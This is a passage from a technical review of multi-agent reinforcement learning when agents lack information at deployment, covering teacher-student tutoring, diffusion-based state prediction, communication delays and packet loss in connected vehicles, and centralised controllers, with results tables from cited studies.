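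This can solve the corridor problem, which ADVISOR can't. For a teacher that knows where the prize is and will open the door itself, walking past the button is worth 1 and pressing it first is worth 0.9. If a student that can only guess takes over at the doors half the time, walking past is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Pressing the button is still worth 0.9, because the student can then choose correctly too. The teacher therefore learns to press it, and the student can copy that. (The real method uses the student's top choice, so if the student favours one door, the result depends on where the prize is.) The correction wouldn't help at the original two doors, because opening a door ends the episode before the student can take over.

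The main comparison was with CADP, which also lets agents share observations during training but gradually removes the connections between them. The table shows average win rates over five training runs.

| Task | Teacher with communication | Tutored students | CADP | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 96.1% | 80.4% ± 22.5 | 12.4% ± 9.0 | 9.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 85.6% | 90.5% ± 9.2 | 79.0% ± 11.3 | 56.2% |
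| 6h_vs_8z | 84.8% | 63.2% ± 32.4 | 57.6% ± 7.5 | 18.1% |
| zerg_10_vs_11 | 34.8% | 27.9% ± 3.7 | 14.9% ± 3.3 | 24.5% |

In Hallway, three agents in corridors of different lengths must all step into the goal at the same moment. Agents that communicate can wait until everyone is ready. Without communication, they can still succeed without knowing whether the others are ready, by counting steps and entering at an agreed time, but they have to find such a convention. Imitation did not solve the task without the two corrections.

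Tutoring and CADP both reduce guidance over time, but CADP removes messages that the agents use to act, so they have to keep adapting to less information. Wojtala and colleagues argue that this makes learning harder as training proceeds. In tutoring, the students never receive the messages. The schedule reduces only the teacher's share of the acting, and the teacher's labels continue to the end. This difference mattered less on easier maps, where plain imitation usually matched the communicating teacher and CADP sometimes did better than the imitating students.

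Saleh Abadi and colleagues criticise one-way schedules because guidance doesn't return if the policy later goes wrong. Wojtala and colleagues provide a limited test of this criticism in Hallway, where they also tried a schedule that repeatedly brought the teacher back. It was a good alternative to the one-way schedule, but not clearly better. Timing did matter, since the best one-way schedule for Hallway reduced the teacher's share of actions to its minimum of 5% after 60% of training, while several other settings solved the task in only three of five runs.

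On 6h_vs_8z, students trained by imitation alone did better than tutored ones, apparently because of the change to the teacher's learning target. This may be because the teacher adjusted to mistakes its students would soon have stopped making.

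## Can the missing information be supplied at deployment?

Engineers can supply some of the missing information by having agents predict the global state from their histories, share their observations, or leave decisions to a central controller that has every agent's data. Each option makes the deployed system depend on a new component (a predictor, a network link or the controller), so it matters what the agents do when that component fails.

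### Predicting the global state

The simplest predictor is a network g that learns in the simulator, where its output can be checked against the true state s. A common training loss is the squared error,

E‖s − g(h)‖²,

which is lowest when g outputs the average of the states that fit the history h. If the prize's position is −1 for the left door and +1 for the right, the best output at the two closed doors is 0, which puts the prize in the wall between them. Predicting a separate probability for each fact avoids such impossible states but loses track of which facts go together. If two enemies are either both on the left or both on the right, each has a 50% chance of being on the left, and those two numbers don't reveal that the enemies are together.

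Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeDiff*, therefore use a diffusion model, which can output any one of several plausible states. During training, they add random noise ε to the true state and teach a network to predict that noise:

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₖ s + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε, x, z, k)‖² + β KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z | x)).

Here k is the noise level, ᾱₖ sets how much of the state remains at that level, and x is the information the agent will have at deployment. The extra variable z helps the model select among states that fit the same x. In training, q produces z using the true state, and the KL term trains p to produce a similar z from x alone. At deployment, the agent starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a state remains.

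Every output now looks like a real state, but it may be the wrong one. Yang and colleagues prove that

E‖ŝ − s‖² ≤ 2W² + 4 Var(s | x),

where ŝ is the predicted state and W measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Even a perfect model, with W = 0, keeps an error that depends on how much x leaves open. At the two doors, a perfect model names the wrong door half the time, for an average squared error of 2. The impossible average has an error of only 1, so squared error is a poor guide to which prediction is more useful.

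A predictor can only make the information in its input easier for the policy to use. GlobeDiff did better than other ways of inferring hidden information on most StarCraft maps. Yang and colleagues had made the maps harder by removing enemy types and health from the observations; cutting the sight range from 9 to 3 had lowered MAPPO's win rate by only 0.03. On the SMACv2 maps, however, the predictor received all the agents' observations, so the agents also needed a network link. With a simpler predictor in place of the diffusion model, the method did not significantly outperform plain MAPPO on most maps.

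### Training on true states, acting on predicted ones

A second mismatch arises if the policy learns from true states but receives predicted ones at deployment. Suppose a model predicts the correct door 80% of the time. A policy trained on the prize's true position opens whichever door is predicted and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. A policy trained with the model's predictions can learn to peek first and earn 0.9. Opening the predicted door without peeking is better only if the prediction is right more than 95% of the time.

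*GlobeDiff* has this mismatch because it trains the policy on the true state to save computing time. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) calls a similar problem "latent state drift". Its agents share a memory built from everyone's observations during training, but at deployment each agent must build its own memory from local observations. The paper argues that this local memory is still sufficient for the policy. That can be true only if the other agents' observations don't matter or each agent can infer what matters in them.

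Liang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-Guided Policy*, presented at the ICLR conference, remove the mismatch by having agents act on reconstructed states from the start. Their method, RGP, doesn't reconstruct the whole global state. During training, a guidance module reads the true state and produces a summary for each agent, giving more weight to the units that matter most to it. A diffusion model learns to reproduce this summary from the agent's own observation and memory. The training loss has four parts:

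L = L_state + L_memory + L_decision + L_guidance.

The first is the diffusion loss. The second keeps the agent's memory close to the one it would have built from true summaries, because small errors at each step can otherwise accumulate. The last two train the action values, using the reconstructed and true summaries respectively.

Liang and colleagues compared RGP with PTDE and SIDiff, two earlier methods that train on true states and deploy on reconstructed ones. Each pair of figures in the table shows average win rates over three runs, first with the true state at deployment and then with the reconstruction.

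| Map | PTDE | SIDiff | RGP | QMIX, no reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 77.6%, 67.4% | 10.5%, 10.0% | 79.3%, 76.9% | 70.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 71.2%, 52.4% | 29.7%, 23.8% | 76.5%, 73.1% | 38.1% |
| SMACv2, Protoss | 73.2%, 64.4% | 59.8%, 25.3% | 76.9%, 76.2% | 69.4% |
| SMACv2, Terran | 71.6%, 63.4% | 68.1%, 47.8% | 73.1%, 75.0% | 72.8% |

With reconstructed states, PTDE did worse than plain QMIX on three of the four maps, so adding a predictor can hurt a team's performance. RGP lost little or nothing when it switched to reconstructions. Its performance fell when Liang and colleagues introduced the same mismatch that the older methods have, which supports their explanation.

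RGP's lead over QMIX was small on some maps, and it shrank in absolute terms when the agents could see very little. On the Protoss map, narrowing each agent's field of view from 360 to 90 degrees lowered QMIX's win rate from 69.4% to 27.6%, while RGP's win rate at 90 degrees was 37.2%. At 30 degrees, QMIX won 7.2% of games and RGP won 10.1%. Reconstruction recovered only a small part of the win rate lost to the narrower view.

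A diffusion model's wrong predictions look as realistic as its right ones, so its failures are not obvious. Sampling several states and comparing them would reveal some of the uncertainty, but GlobeDiff's policy acts on a single sample. Agents that sample separately may also act on different predictions of the same global state.

Predicting one part of the global state can work better than sharing more of it. Bloom, Paliwal and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global State Prediction*, studied simulated robots attached to an object they had to carry past obstacles. Each robot shared the average of its 24 proximity sensors, and a network used these averages to predict how the group would turn. Robots with this prediction did better than both robots that exchanged no messages and robots that broadcast all their positions and velocities. They still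 needed a communication link to share their sensor averages.

### Connected cars with late messages

Communication can give an agent information that it could not infer from its own history, but only if the messages arrive. Suppose a partner can see the prize and radios its location to the agent at the two doors. Sending the message doesn't reduce the reward, but 20% of messages are lost. An agent trained with a perfect link never needs to peek, so it guesses when no message comes and earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average. An agent trained with the unreliable link learns to peek when no message comes and earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Training with perfect messages recreates the original problem, with the message as the privileged information.

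In *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) prepared agents for any level of communication at deployment, from none to full. When a teammate's observation is missing, a predictor estimates it. The method consistently beat the alternatives they tested.

Connected cars face the same problem, and their messages arrive late as well as getting lost. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies under CTDE in the CARLA simulator, then ran them without further training on real one-tenth-scale cars. Each car combines its own sensor data with delayed information from its neighbours, then chooses an action such as changing lane or braking. During training, an extra critic estimates the worst-case return when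 the observations used to choose an action may be wrong.

A safety shield checks each command before the car carries it out. It uses a function h that is positive when the car is safe, and picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

For example, let h be the distance to the car ahead beyond a safe minimum, and let γ be 0.5 per second. The gap may shrink at up to γh, which is 5 metres per second when h is 10 metres and 1 metre per second when h is 2 metres. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop. The shield also relies on neighbours' messages, so Smith and colleagues widened its safety margins to allow for delays up to some limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover messages that never arrive.

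The tests with small cars used a three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, each with zero, one or two obstacles. The table gives the total collisions across these six settings. The simulated tests ran for 50 episodes with messages delayed by two steps, except in the first row, where the delay varied from zero to five.

| Version | Collisions, small cars | Collisions, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, trained with varying delays | 0 | 0 |
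| Full method, trained with a fixed two-step delay | 0 | 2 |
| No messages between cars | 4 | not reported |
| Trained without delays | 6 | 15 |
| No safety shield | 12 | 42 |
| Trained with random noise instead of delays | 20 | 10 |

Cars without messages took 7 to 14% longer to finish than cars with the same controller that had trained with varying delays. The shield also corrected them more often (18.7% of cases versus 11.4%). They had fewer collisions than cars that received messages but hadn't trained for delays, though the collision counts are too small to show that late messages are worse than none.

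The shield seems to have contributed more to safety than the worst-case critic. In the simulation, removing the shield raised collisions from 2 to 42, and removing the robust training as well raised them only to 45. Smith and colleagues didn't report a version that kept the shield and removed only the worst-case critic. The evidence on noisy messages is also indirect, since it comes from a policy trained with noise. That policy may have done badly partly because it had no comparable safety constraint.

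The small cars' Wi-Fi link had a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds, whereas Smith and colleagues put the usual delay on real road networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds. The hardware tests show that the policies can work on physical cars, but most of the evidence about long delays comes from the simulation.

### When messages do not arrive

Losing some messages usually does little harm if new ones come often. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a junction without traffic lights where half of the 90 vehicles were connected. Each connected vehicle at the front of its lane decides ten times a second whether to stop or go. If an update on other vehicles' positions and speeds fails to arrive, it uses the last one it received. Losing 10 to 50% of these updates, or delaying them by 30 to 180 milliseconds, hardly changed the collision rate or the share of vehicles that got through, but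 crossings took longer.

If half of the updates are lost, independently of one another, a car waits an average of 0.2 seconds for a new one. Another car at the target speed of 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres in that time, so the old record is still roughly right.

Losing a whole type of message did more damage. The cars also tell one another whether they intend to stop or go, and each checks the others' intentions before acting on its own intention. When Fan and colleagues removed this exchange, the share of vehicles that got through fell from 97.5% to 90.8%, and the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%. That was still much better than sending every connected car through without coordination, where 70.0% got through and the collision rate was 6.56%.

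Packet loss mattered more at a junction with blocked views in *SwarmDrive* (2026). Cars succeeded 95.3% of the time with no loss, 85.9% with 20% loss and 76.9% with 40%. A car that receives no support can still decide by itself. Adding cars helps only up to a point, because they share a radio channel. In a harsher test where more cars meant more packet loss, success rose from 69.8% for one car to 92.6% for four, then fell to 86.5% for eight, as packet loss reached 18.6%.

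Robots can cope with longer gaps in communication if they can keep following an existing plan. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) cut off messages for up to 95% of timesteps. The robots had not trained for this, but each could fall back on its earlier plan, and success declined gradually as the gaps grew. In an example run at 95%, only one robot completed the task.

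Wrong messages can be worse than missing ones. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested four agents that combined their detections of objects on a grid. Dropping messages didn't hurt, because the agents' own detections were reliable. But the rule for combining detections accepted every object that any agent reported, so outdated or conflicting reports filled the shared map with objects that weren't there. The detection score fell from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100.

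Some recent driving systems have not yet been tested with communication delays or packet loss. *IntNet* (2026), in which cars share their intentions, leaves both to future work.

### One controller for the whole team

The third option is to give up decentralised execution and use a controller that receives every agent's observations. This avoids some losses that separate agents can't, such as those at the two narrow passages. The controller would still have to peek at the two doors if no agent could see behind them.

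Central controllers usually become harder to train as teams grow, because their inputs and outputs grow with the number of agents. Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, limit this growth by using the same small network for every agent. Each layer computes

outputᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh(w(x̄)),

where xᵢ is agent i's input and x̄ is the average over all agents. The first term handles what the agent itself observes, and the second adds a bounded summary of the whole team. Swapping two agents' inputs swaps their outputs, which is what "permutation equivariant" means. The layer has at most twice as many parameters as a purely local one of the same width, however many agents share it.

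A potential weakness of this design is that agents with identical inputs get identical outputs. Two big agents at the narrow passages would then choose the same passage and jam it. Xu and colleagues include each agent's identity in its input so the network can distinguish them.

They kept the centralised training of several CTDE algorithms and changed only the policy network. The table compares the best policies trained with two of those algorithms, using win rates for StarCraft and total rewards for the rest.

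| Task | QMIX, separate | QMIX, central | QPLEX, separate | QPLEX, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 42.8% | 61.3% | 0% | 57.5% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 65.9% | 75.9% | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| corridor | 93.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 99.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Warehouse, tiny map | 21.5 | 27.4 | 23.2 | 44.6 |
| Warehouse, small map | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Eight agents covering landmarks | −6,425 | −5,992 | −6,424 | −5,466 |

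The central policies did better everywhere except on 27m_vs_30m, where separate agents already won almost every battle. Training took 7 to 22% longer on the StarCraft maps. In the landmark task, Xu and colleagues hid the agents' teammates from view, so the central policy could add more.

The extra information probably doesn't account for all of these gains. Xu and colleagues credit part of them to their network design, and an ordinary central network did worse than theirs in the landmark task. Yang and colleagues also found that giving MAPPO's agents everyone's observations directly made them do worse on some maps.

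Xu and colleagues acknowledge that central policies depend on communication and synchronisation, but their experiments assume that both work perfectly. Their network accepts any number of agents, so a robot cut off from its team could in principle run it on its own observation alone. They didn't test this, and a single observation would be very different from the inputs the network was trained on.

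Driving researchers have tried central control too. In *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a roadside unit with a view of a whole simulated junction controlled the steering and acceleration of up to three cars. Over 10,000 test episodes, between 0.01% and 0.03% ended in a collision or timeout, compared with 5.31% for a single car running the conventional driving software Autoware. The two systems also differ in ways other than their view of the junction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the wider view. The controller computed its commands in at most 43 milliseconds, within the 100 available. Yu and colleagues left real-world trials to future work and didn't report what the cars do if the roadside unit or its link to them fails.

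In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation test, a coordinator tells four agents which points on a grid to visit, and the agents have no other way of knowing. They reached 96.7% of the points with a perfect link, 10.0% when 80% of messages were lost, and 3.6% with no messages. Sending every message twice raised the figure at 80% loss to 21.9%. The test is deliberately extreme, since agents without orders wander at random.

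A safer arrangement gives each vehicle its own policy. In *DH-VLM* (Song, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a roadside model sends guidance to a car that has already interpreted the scene from its own sensors. If guidance arrives, the car processes the scene again with it. Otherwise, the car uses its first result. If the link fails, the car loses the roadside unit's wider view but can still drive. How well it then drives depends on how well its policy learned to cope with local observations.
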